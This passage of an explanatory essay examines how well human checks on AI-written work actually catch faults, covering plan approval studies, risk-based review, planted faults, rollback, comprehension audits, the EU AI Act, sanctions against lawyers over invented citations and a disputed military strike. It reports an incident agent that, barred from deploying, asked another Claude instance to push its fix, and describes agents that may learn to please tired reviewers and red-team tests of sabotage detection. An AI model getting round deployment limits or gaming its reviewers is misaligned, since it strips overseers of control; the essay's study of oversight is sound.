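| T1 | Nothing that affects the finished program | Text editor | AI that tidies meeting notes |
| T2 | Leave a fault undetected, but not create one | Test-coverage tool | AI reviewer or proof checker |
| T3 | Put a fault into the program | Compiler | Language model that writes code |

The standard requires documentation of how T2 and T3 tools behave and, where a tool could affect safety, an assessment of how it might fail. For T3 tools, engineers also need evidence that the tool behaves as documented, either from validation or from a record of successful use. A compiler can meet this requirement because the programming language's definition determines what each source program should do. No document determines the right program for a request in English, so a language model can hardly meet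 it. Under the standard, engineers should also qualify each new version of a tool, and AI companies replace their models every few months.

Where such evidence is missing, IEC 61508 lets engineers control the effects of the tool's faults in other ways, such as checking its output. For AI-written code, the checking tool then matters more than the model that wrote the code. A proof checker fits the T2 requirements well because its rules are fixed and documented, while an AI reviewer fits them poorly because nobody can specify in advance which faults it will find. For the hydrogen shutdown, an engineer could therefore let a language model write the code and verify it with a proof checker, but someone would still have to notice that the specification ignores dead sensors.

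### Work without a complete specification

Most analyses and plans have no complete specification. For the chemical plant's ten-year maintenance plan, a program could check the budget and the dates. It could even prove that technicians will inspect every pipe before it becomes too thin, as long as the pipes corrode at the predicted rate. Suppose a pipe has 3 millimetres to spare and the plan assumes that it loses 0.1 millimetres a year. The pipe would last 30 years, so an inspection in year nine looks cautious. If it actually loses 0.5 millimetres a year, it fails in year six, before the inspection.

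The assumption about corrosion is like an extra axiom in a Lean proof. The reasoning is valid, but the danger is that the assumption may be false, which no proof checker can test. Data analyses also depend on assumptions like this, including the definitions they use. The quality of a software design is also hard to specify, because it depends on what people will later want from the program.

An AI can help by listing a plan's assumptions separately from the steps that a program has checked. The person can then spend their time checking assumptions, such as corrosion rates, instead of arithmetic. However, no proof can show that the list includes every assumption that matters.

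## Which decisions can a person still meaningfully confirm?

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action, according to Anthropic. People who think the only problem with human confirmation is when it is requested can cite this contrast. They would ask users to confirm fewer, larger decisions.

### Does a 39% rejection rate show scrutiny?

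Anthropic doesn't report why users reject plans. Some users may prefer another design, have forgotten to mention something or have changed their minds. Many rejections are probably routine, because Anthropic's guide to developing software with agents, *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, tells engineers to keep revising a plan until they are happy with it.

Two very different reviewers could both reject 39% of plans. All the other inputs in this table are invented.

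| | Careful reviewer | Arbitrary reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plans that would cause harm | 40% | 1% |
| Harmful plans rejected (detection rate) | 90% | 39% |
| Good plans rejected | 5% | 39% |
| All plans rejected | 39% | 39% |
| Risk reduction factor | 10 | 1.6 |

The rejections suggest that people read plans, since it is hard to ask for a different design without knowing what the agent proposed. But testing whether they would stop a harmful plan requires showing them harmful plans.

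### Approving plans

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can read a project but can't change it until the engineer accepts a written plan. The plan names the files the agent will change, the order of the work and the tests that should prove the changes correct. The playbook advises engineers to ask what the change could break and which step is riskiest, and to keep working on the plan until someone who never saw the conversation could carry it out. A technical lead or architect approves the riskier plans. After the agent writes the code, a reviewer can compare it with the plan.

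Approving a plan before the AI carries it out replaces dozens of small approvals with one larger decision, made while a mistake can still be fixed by editing a document. But a flawed plan can look as sensible as a good one.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an AI assistant on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. For the three tasks with flawed plans, participants' trust matched the quality of the plan in 3% to 27% of cases, compared with 75% to 97% for the three with good plans. People trusted most plans, good or flawed. If trusting a flawed plan counts as missing the flaw, the risk reduction factor was between 1.0 and 1.4.

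Half the participants could also edit the plans. In one task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, and the assistant carried out only one of them. Nobody who had to accept this plan got the right result, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. But on another task, where the plan was already perfect, editing lowered the success rate from 95% to 75% when the assistant then worked unsupervised. The participants were online workers using an older model, and engineers planning changes to their own systems may do better.

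Approving a good plan doesn't guarantee a good result either. In another task, the plan was correct, but the assistant usually chose a travel itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 3% to 6% of runs succeeded when it worked unsupervised, compared with 22% to 23% when people could intervene at each step.

One possible remedy is to make people think about a plan before they accept it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained planted errors, such as a missing step. Some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step, some had to say what would happen if a key step failed, some did both, and the rest only clicked "Proceed".

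People who had to identify an assumption accepted faulty work less often than those who answered the "what if" question, but not significantly less often than those who just clicked. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were lower with the assumptions prompt than with no prompt (odds ratio 0.45). These results are too inconsistent to show that the assumptions prompt offers any protection, although Ghosh and colleagues recommend it. Participants found the "what if" prompt more helpful, even though it had the highest rate of accepted errors.

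Another option is to ask for confirmation at a few points during a long task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that places these points where they should save the most time, by weighing the time an interruption takes against the time needed to redo work after an error. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these checkpoints to a single confirmation at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. That is a good reason to use checkpoints, but it doesn't show that they prevent harm. In the model, a person can correct an error by redoing the work, which wouldn't help if an agent had emailed a customer's medical records to a stranger.

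### Reserving people for critical parts

An organisation can also reserve full human review for places where a fault would do the most damage. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes how Anthropic sorts its code by risk. Some codebases require human approval for every change. In others, AI reviewers can approve changes, and people check a sample of those approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones. A new AI reviewer can only comment, and a person approves the changes, until Anthropic trusts the reviewer to approve them.

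Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, estimates that the company's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That would have been a useful addition, since those bugs had got past the safeguards of the time, but the checks would still have missed about two thirds of them. Clinton adds that the software company Intercom now approves 19% of its pull requests automatically, and that its downtime from breaking changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled. Other things may have changed at Intercom too, so the automatic approvals may not have caused these improvements.

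The main weakness of risk-based review is that the sorting can miss dangerous changes. In the example from Meta, the 10% of changes that the risk model flagged included 60% of the changes that caused incidents. Even a perfect reviewer who read only the flagged changes would therefore reduce incidents by a factor of just 2.5. The sample of automatic approvals matters because it can reveal these misses.

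A well-placed human decision can stop actions that nobody foresaw. Anthropic has an agent that investigates incidents and may write a fix but can't deploy it. After a model upgrade, the agent contacted another Claude instance over Slack, on its own initiative, and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate caught this. The person was judging an unusual event rather than a routine prompt. This is only one case, and Clinton doesn't say how often such gates fail.

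Anthropic has removed the option to confirm a few actions. Claude Code's auto mode is designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. That takes more deliberate effort than clicking "yes", though someone in a hurry can still paste a command without reading it.

### Limiting output to what people can review

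The playbook suggests that an engineer start with two or three agent sessions at once and add more "only while review is keeping up". This limit would severely restrict the team in the earlier worked example, which by the end of the year could read only about 44 of its 91 weekly changes.

The limit would be lower still if the engineers reviewed only as much as they wanted to. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on code review. For ten people working 40 hours a week, that is 28 hours, enough to review about 20 of the 91 changes.

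A limit gives people time to read but doesn't ensure that they do. A team that approves everything within minutes will also appear to be keeping up. The playbook recommends tracking how much merged work needs redoing, but this only reveals faults that somebody notices. To account for the others, the organisation needs to know what share of faults its reviewers catch.

### Planting faults and rotating reviewers

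An organisation can measure that rate by planting faults in ordinary work. Clinton's team tests AI reviewers this way, by trying to get malicious changes past them. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chan and colleagues, oversight red-teaming, which tests whether an organisation's actual oversight would catch an AI system told to sabotage research. As they describe it, the proposal focuses on automated oversight, but the same tests could include people.

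It is hard to collect enough cases without making faults unnaturally common. Suppose the team in the worked example plants a fault in one change out of 100. At 91 changes a week, it would need about 32 weeks to plant the 29 faults required to show a miss rate of at most one in ten. By then the AI, and perhaps the reviewers' habits, would have changed. Planting a fault in one change out of 20 would take about six weeks, but with faults that common, the measured miss rate would probably be lower than the real one.

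Even a rough measurement is much better than none. If reviewers caught 15 of 30 planted faults, the true detection rate would probably lie between 31% and 69%. That is enough to rule out a tenfold reduction in faults, which would require catching 90% of them. But someone must keep a reliable record of the planted faults, because any that reviewers miss could otherwise reach production.

Rotating reviewers might counter the habituation that can build up as people review AI-written code. Houck advises teams not to rely on the same few experts, but also to choose reviewers who know the code. These aims conflict because a newcomer who isn't habituated also knows less about what the code should do. Rotation also can't help much where even fresh reviewers do badly. If rotation had kept Anthropic's testers at the 17% catch rate they had early in a session, their risk reduction factor would still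 have been only 1.2.

### Making mistakes reversible

The hydrogen-bunkering design tolerated human error because a separate shutdown system backed up the operator. The nearest counterpart in software is a staged release with automatic rollback. A change first reaches a small share of users. If a monitor detects trouble, the system restores the previous version before the change spreads.

Suppose harm grows with the number of users affected, the first stage covers a share s of them, and the monitor detects a fault at that stage with probability m. Compared with an immediate release to everyone with no rollback, the remaining harm is:

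m × s + (1 − m)

If the first stage covers 1% of users and the monitor detects 90% of faults, about 11% of the harm remains, a reduction by a factor of about 9. Shrinking the first stage to 0.1% would raise that factor only to about 10, because nearly all the remaining harm comes from faults the monitor misses. If the monitor detects only half the faults, the harm falls by only about half, however small the first stage is.

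The monitor responds to how the program behaves rather than how the code looks, so it is less likely than a second reviewer to miss the same faults as the first reviewer. If a reviewer stops half the harmful changes and the monitor's misses are independent of the reviewer's, the factor of 9 becomes 18.

The playbook includes a monitor of this kind. An ordinary program, with no AI, compares a measurement such as the rate of server errors with its average over the past 30 days. Its response depends on how far the measurement has moved:

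- At one standard deviation from the average, the program only makes a record.
- At two, it starts an AI agent that can investigate but change nothing.
- At three, the agent may propose a fix for review or start a rollback procedure that people approved in advance.

The program would match the hydrogen shutdown more closely if it started the rollback itself, because protection would then not depend on an agent choosing correctly. Some of these rollbacks would be needless. If the measurements were independent and normally distributed, about one in 740 would exceed the upper limit by chance, which is one every two or three days with a check every five minutes. The playbook's example avoids most needless rollbacks by rolling back only when there has been a recent release.

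An untested rollback may fail when it is needed, as the back-up switch at Buncefield did. The playbook therefore says rollback should be the most rehearsed part of the release process, a single command that the team runs regularly in a test environment. It also gives agents less freedom when the stakes are higher. Agents can release software freely to a development environment, but a named release manager must authorise a release to real users.

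Rollback protects only against reversible harm that appears quickly. It can restore an old program but can't recall leaked data, and a security hole may cause no errors until an attacker finds it. Whether an action is reversible can also depend on circumstances. A command that resets a project to its last saved version is harmless if everything is saved, but otherwise it destroys the unsaved work. Auto mode now checks for unsaved work before it evaluates such a command.

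People are most useful for decisions that are irreversible and rare enough that someone can spend an hour on each. They still need to understand the system to make those decisions well.

### What is code review for?

Brian Houck of DX, a company that studies developer productivity, and Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, disagree about how people should maintain that understanding. They debated it on a conference panel and then in print.

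In August 2026, Houck argued that teams are about to automate code review, forgetting that it does more than find faults. Review also spreads knowledge, builds shared ownership and shows junior engineers how experienced ones think. Without it, people may gradually lose their understanding of why their software works as it does. Houck thinks teams should first improve their review habits by keeping changes small, explaining them and protecting time for review. In a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers, only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of the code under review. Once teams have improved these habits, Houck thinks AI should take over routine checks and leave the final decision to people.

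Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, replied in September that these benefits are real but come too late if people wait for a finished change. Laycock argues that teams should compare solutions before building one, and that juniors should learn how experts think by working beside them as they think through a problem. To do this, Laycock recommends design sessions and pair programming, along with automatic tests of important architectural rules. People would then review finished code only in exceptional cases, such as when a change crosses a security boundary, could do widespread damage or leaves the team unsure.

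In *Fragments* (March 2026), Martin Fowler, a colleague of Laycock's, agreed that the purpose of review is to steer the code in a good direction rather than to catch bugs, and added that it also helps people communicate.

Houck and Laycock would both automate routine checks and reserve people for risky changes. They differ mainly on whether compulsory review of finished code is a good way to keep people informed. Laycock is more convincing about volume, because a review that nobody has time to do properly teaches very little. But Laycock's exceptions depend on people noticing that a change is unusual or that they don't understand it, and a team that no longer knows its code well may feel confident when it shouldn't. Design sessions also can't reveal where an agent departed from the design.

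Neither presents evidence on how many harmful changes each approach would stop. But their disagreement could be tested by checking how well people understand the systems they are responsible for.

Litt (2026), a design engineer at Notion, suggests an informal version of such a test in *Understanding is the new bottleneck*. He uses quizzes to check his understanding of code that agents have written. He also uses explanatory documents and small interactive models of the system. Developers can adopt this immediately, but nothing stops them from skipping the quiz or releasing the code after failing it.

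### How a comprehension audit works

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits with consequences for use at the leading AI laboratories. Independent experts would question the people responsible for a piece of research or development to find out whether they understand it. The auditors would ideally come from outside the company but work inside it for months, with access to code, documents and experiments.

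An audit covers a contribution, which is a meaningful piece of work such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. One contribution may include hundreds of agent runs. The auditors question the people who directed the work and accepted its results, no matter how much of it AI did. No one person has to know everything, but for each important aspect of the work, at least one of them must be able to answer the auditors' questions.

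The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. The contributors get too little notice to learn the material from scratch. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. The required depth varies by subject.

| Subject | Understanding required |
|---|---|
| Architecture and design | Thorough |
| How the software behaves, including when it fails | Thorough |
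| How the work was done and why decisions were made | Thorough |
| Main findings | Good familiarity |
| Analysis of the results | Good familiarity |
| Why a trained model behaves as it does | No more than is usual in the industry |

The audit requires only the knowledge that researchers would normally have had if they had done the work themselves. The last row addresses the objection that nobody fully understands modern AI models.

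Bodkin and colleagues illustrate a failure with a fictional team whose software runs many training experiments and automatically passes the best model to other teams. The team's leader explains the design well and says that the software excludes experiments that stop early. When an auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague finds that the code instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed experiments. The software could therefore select a model from an unfinished experiment, and nobody knows whether it ever has. Every change to the software had passed its tests and review.

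#### What a failure stops

After a failed audit, the contributors must stop developing the contribution, and the company must pause any release that depends on it, including internal use. The pause lasts until the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. In the fictional case, the team must find out whether an unfinished experiment ever won, correct the scoring, and show that it now understands the code. Less serious gaps lead to a conditional pass with a deadline.

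After repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, a whole unit can lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. The company can't avoid this by delaying, because a missed meeting also puts the work on hold, and an appeal doesn't lift the restrictions. Individuals should face no punishment, because punishment would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

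#### How many audits are enough?

Auditors can examine only a sample. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that a randomly chosen one passes is 1 − f, and the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To make this at least 99%, n must be at least ln(0.01) / ln(1 − f). For a failure rate of 25%, that comes to just over 16, so the auditors need 17 audits.

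| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |

A programme of 17 audits a quarter would thus almost certainly reveal a widespread loss of understanding. If only 5% of contributions would fail an audit, the programme would have a 58% chance of finding at least one. Bodkin and colleagues, who measured a sharp drop in review comments on GitHub, suggest that auditors also choose some contributions based on warning signs like this.

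The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that auditors always recognise a failure. If they recognised only half, a failure rate of 25% would look like 12.5%, and they would need 35 audits instead of 17. Even after 17 passes in a row, the auditors could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 16% of contributions would fail.

Random audits are a weak barrier against a single dangerous fault. If a laboratory completes 200 contributions a quarter and audits 17, each contribution has an 8.5% chance of being audited. A person can also understand their work and still be wrong about it. In a second fictional case, an engineer can't explain a strange test result and gives a flawed reason for disregarding it, but passes because they know what happened and can discuss what they got wrong.

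The larger benefit of audits may come from their effect on people who expect that they could be audited next. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. If audits had the same effect, people could catch a larger share of errors even in work that no auditor examines.

Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits. The proposed pilot would include at least 22 audits over about three months and would have no power to stop a release. Bodkin and colleagues want to see whether auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time. The pilot would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of laboratory staff's time. At that rate, the 90 audits needed to detect a 5% failure rate would take about 4,100 auditor hours.

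If a pilot finds no gaps, either the staff understand their work or the audits can't detect that they don't. To find out which, the organisers could have some volunteers pose as the contributors to work they had only skimmed, without telling the auditors, and count how many pass.

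## Who answers for the outcome when the human check is nominal?

Comprehension audits would hold people to account for AI-written work before it does any harm. Most existing rules require an organisation to put someone in charge of overseeing an AI system, but courts or regulators usually ask what that person did only after something has gone wrong. Someone whose check was only nominal can therefore still take the blame.

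### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. Article 14 of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, which are mainly safety components of regulated products and systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and asylum. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able to:

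- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

The AI Act names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this second check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users.

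According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for the sensitive uses were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Those for regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

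Article 14 won't cover most work by coding agents, because ordinary software development is not on the list of sensitive uses. But a company that builds an agent to sift job applications becomes the provider of a high-risk system, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). This holds even if a person confirms each result, because under the Commission's draft guidelines human involvement "has no effect" on the classification.

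A provider may be able to avoid this by deciding for itself that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for example because a person has already made an assessment and the system is not meant to replace or influence that assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias may still lead the person to defer to the AI.

### Does the oversight have to work?

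A weak reading of Article 14 would let a provider comply by supplying a clear interface, a stop button and a warning about automation bias, while a stronger reading would also require the oversight to work. The wording partly supports both. People must be able to oversee the system "effectively", but the provider only has to enable them to "remain aware" of the bias, and the article sets no detection rate or other measure of success.

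Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a simple notification requirement. They favour the stronger reading, because a requirement for effective oversight means little if nobody assesses whether the measures achieved anything. That seems right, but the stronger reading would be hard to enforce for several reasons:

- One bad approval rarely proves automation bias, since a careful person might have made the same mistake.
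- It is expensive to recreate the decision as an experiment. Courts would probably rely on expert witnesses, who could check, for instance, how quickly the overseer approved each case.
- The right answer may be unclear. Suppose ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the AI selects four men and three women. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which fails a common 80% test of fairness, but an overseer could reasonably judge the process fair.
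- The provider must make overseers aware of the bias, but the deployer controls their workload, which also affects it.

Planting faults would solve some of these problems, because the organisation knows the right answer for each fault it plants. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that legislators will require it, given the cost. The technical standards that will spell out the EU AI Act's requirements are late, and ISO/IEC TS 22440 is also unfinished. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart.

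EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and this restriction can cover decisions that a human nominally makes. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as a solely automated decision if the lender's final decision depends decisively on the score. This holds even if a person at the lender can decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with Article 14 and still be making automated decisions in this sense. The court's test has a practical advantage over a test of the overseer's awareness because it concerns what determined the outcome.

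### Blame without control

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a person who supervises an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, which protects the system at the person's expense. In Naito's summary, this person takes on responsibility without retaining meaningful control.

Suppose an engineer approves the fiftieth permission prompt of the day, and the command deletes a customer's database. The log records who clicked "yes", so the company can blame human error, retrain the engineer and leave the prompts as they were. This is unfair to the engineer and leaves the next customer no safer.

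In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Green found that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. Green proposes that agencies instead justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that the proposed oversight works.

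A human check that catches some errors could still leave people worse off if it leads an agency to adopt an algorithm it would otherwise refuse. Suppose an algorithm wrongly rejects 5% of valid benefit claims. Officials would not use it alone, but they adopt it because they expect a reviewer to catch 90% of the errors, which would leave 0.5%. If the reviewer catches only 30%, the agency wrongly rejects 3.5% of valid claims. That is better than the algorithm alone, but claimants are worse off than before unless the previous system wrongly rejected at least 3.5%.

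#### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The right-hand column applies them to code review.

| Condition | What it means for someone reviewing AI-written code |
|---|---|
| Causal power | They can stop the change from taking effect |
| Epistemic access | They can find out what the change does and what could go wrong |
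| Self-control | They can keep their attention on the task |
| Fitting intentions | They want to catch faults, not just clear the queue |

A permission prompt reliably gives the reviewer only the chance to refuse. A command's name may hide what it does, attention declines over a long session, and a company that sets targets for merged code gives its reviewers a reason to approve. The employer has more influence than the reviewer over several of these conditions, so it should bear much of the responsibility when they undermine the check.

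*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agent systems make people worse at overseeing them. The more work an agent does, the less practice people get doing it themselves. They lose skill and stop following the details closely, so they are less prepared to step in when the agent fails. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

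Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies may train an agent on approvals, treating them as a sign that it did well. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make the next review even less careful.

The evidence for long-term decline is still limited. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' accounts of their own experience and on early studies of other uses of AI, and they present the feedback loop as a potential problem. Anthropic's testers could have done so badly without any long-term decline, since people easily miss rare dangers.

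Their proposed remedies include regular practice without AI, breaks, an end to targets for output volume, and overseers who don't benefit from approving the work. They partly agree with people who expect better tools to solve the problem, but point out that a better interface can't by itself cure the fatigue of a long session. They also suggest asking reviewers what assumption their approval depends on, though a similar prompt gave inconsistent results in the earlier experiment with 214 people.

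Mitchell and colleagues would use planted errors to decide when an overseer needs a break or retraining. They acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to evaluate staff. An employer that punished overseers for missing planted errors would again be blaming individuals for conditions they don't control.

### Does accountability make people check more carefully?

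Defenders of human confirmation reply that a named person who expects to answer for mistakes has a good reason to look for them. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among people they had made accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

The evidence from professionals is weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) studied airline pilots in simulated flights and found that holding them accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

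Holding reviewers accountable also doesn't give them more time. Lijo's model gave 24 minutes per output for very costly faults. At that rate, checking 2,000 outputs would take 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. A reviewer with less time could avoid blame only by leaving outputs in a queue or rejecting more of them, including good ones.

The other argument for naming a person is that victims need someone to hold responsible. But an individual reviewer may not be able to pay for the damage and often didn't choose the system or the workload. The AI Act instead places its oversight duties on providers and deployers, which have more money and control. An organisation can still name a person internally, so that someone has the authority to say no.

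### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Court filings are a good test of whether accountability works, because a lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its contents and can usually find out within minutes whether a cited case exists. In 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls expecting the story to "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake, and calls that assumption naive.

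Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions about AI-invented material in court filings. It contained an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal data vendor Vaquill (2026). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026), but cases involving lawyers have also become much more common.

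| Year | US decisions involving a lawyer | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 2024 | 14 | 1.2 |
| 2025 | 207 | 17 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 | 39 |

The threat of sanctions hasn't eliminated the problem, but it may have reduced it. Many more lawyers now use AI. In a survey Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates at law firms used it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Courts and opposing lawyers may also have become better at spotting invented cases. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs lawyers have filed, so the share containing invented cases could have fallen. The database also leaves out invented cases that lawyers removed before filing.

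The penalties may also be too small or too unlikely to deter people. Vaquill found that the database recorded a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. Among the 158 entries that listed a payment of more than $1, the median payment was $3,000. If a lawyer could save $300 worth of time by not checking a brief, a $3,000 penalty would outweigh the saving only if the chance of paying it were above 10%. Damage to the lawyer's reputation and the risk of suspension add to the deterrent. On 24 November 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer over four invented cases and other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

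These lawyers could have looked up the cases, so most of them are not moral crumple zones. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes one who submitted invented quotations even though he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. When told about the quotations, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, so the court spared the firm and made the lawyer pay $2,500 personally.

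Courts can also consider how much control a person had. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two of them. The third was local counsel, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

Holding someone accountable can also compensate others. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. But the judge had also imposed sanctions that ended the case, so the client may have suffered for the lawyer's failure.

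Some courts are making the duty to check more explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new rule under which filers must verify that the legal authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". It is sensible to ask a person to confirm this because the task is specific and software can do much of the checking. This check wouldn't catch what Hicks calls arguments that quietly hurt the client, which take legal judgement to recognise.

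### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled military system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The EU's AI Act offers no remedy here, because it excludes systems used only for military purposes.

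The cause of the school strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Even if a human did make the final decision, they may not have examined the target closely or had the information to recognise a mistake.

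The number of strikes doesn't show this either. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which would leave almost no time for checking if one person had approved them all in sequence. But 50 teams sharing the targets and working around the clock could have spent 72 minutes on each, and planners may have examined many of them before the war began. Even so, reviewers may not have used the time available.

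Each of the reported causes would point to a different failure of oversight:

- **Outdated intelligence:** If the AI and the person relied on the same old records, even a long and careful check could have missed the school. Much of the responsibility would lie with whoever was supposed to keep the records current.
- **Ignored warnings:** Someone noticed a problem but lacked the power to stop the strike, or failed to persuade those who had it. In that case, the people who dismissed the warnings should answer for it.
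- **Over-reliance on AI:** The person who approved the strike may have failed to check properly. Commanders would share the blame if they had set a pace that made proper checking impossible.

More than one of these may be true. To find out who should answer for the strike, investigators would need to know who approved it, what information and warnings that person had, and how long they spent on the decision. Records of the other approvals that day would help show whether this was one person's lapse or how the whole system worked.
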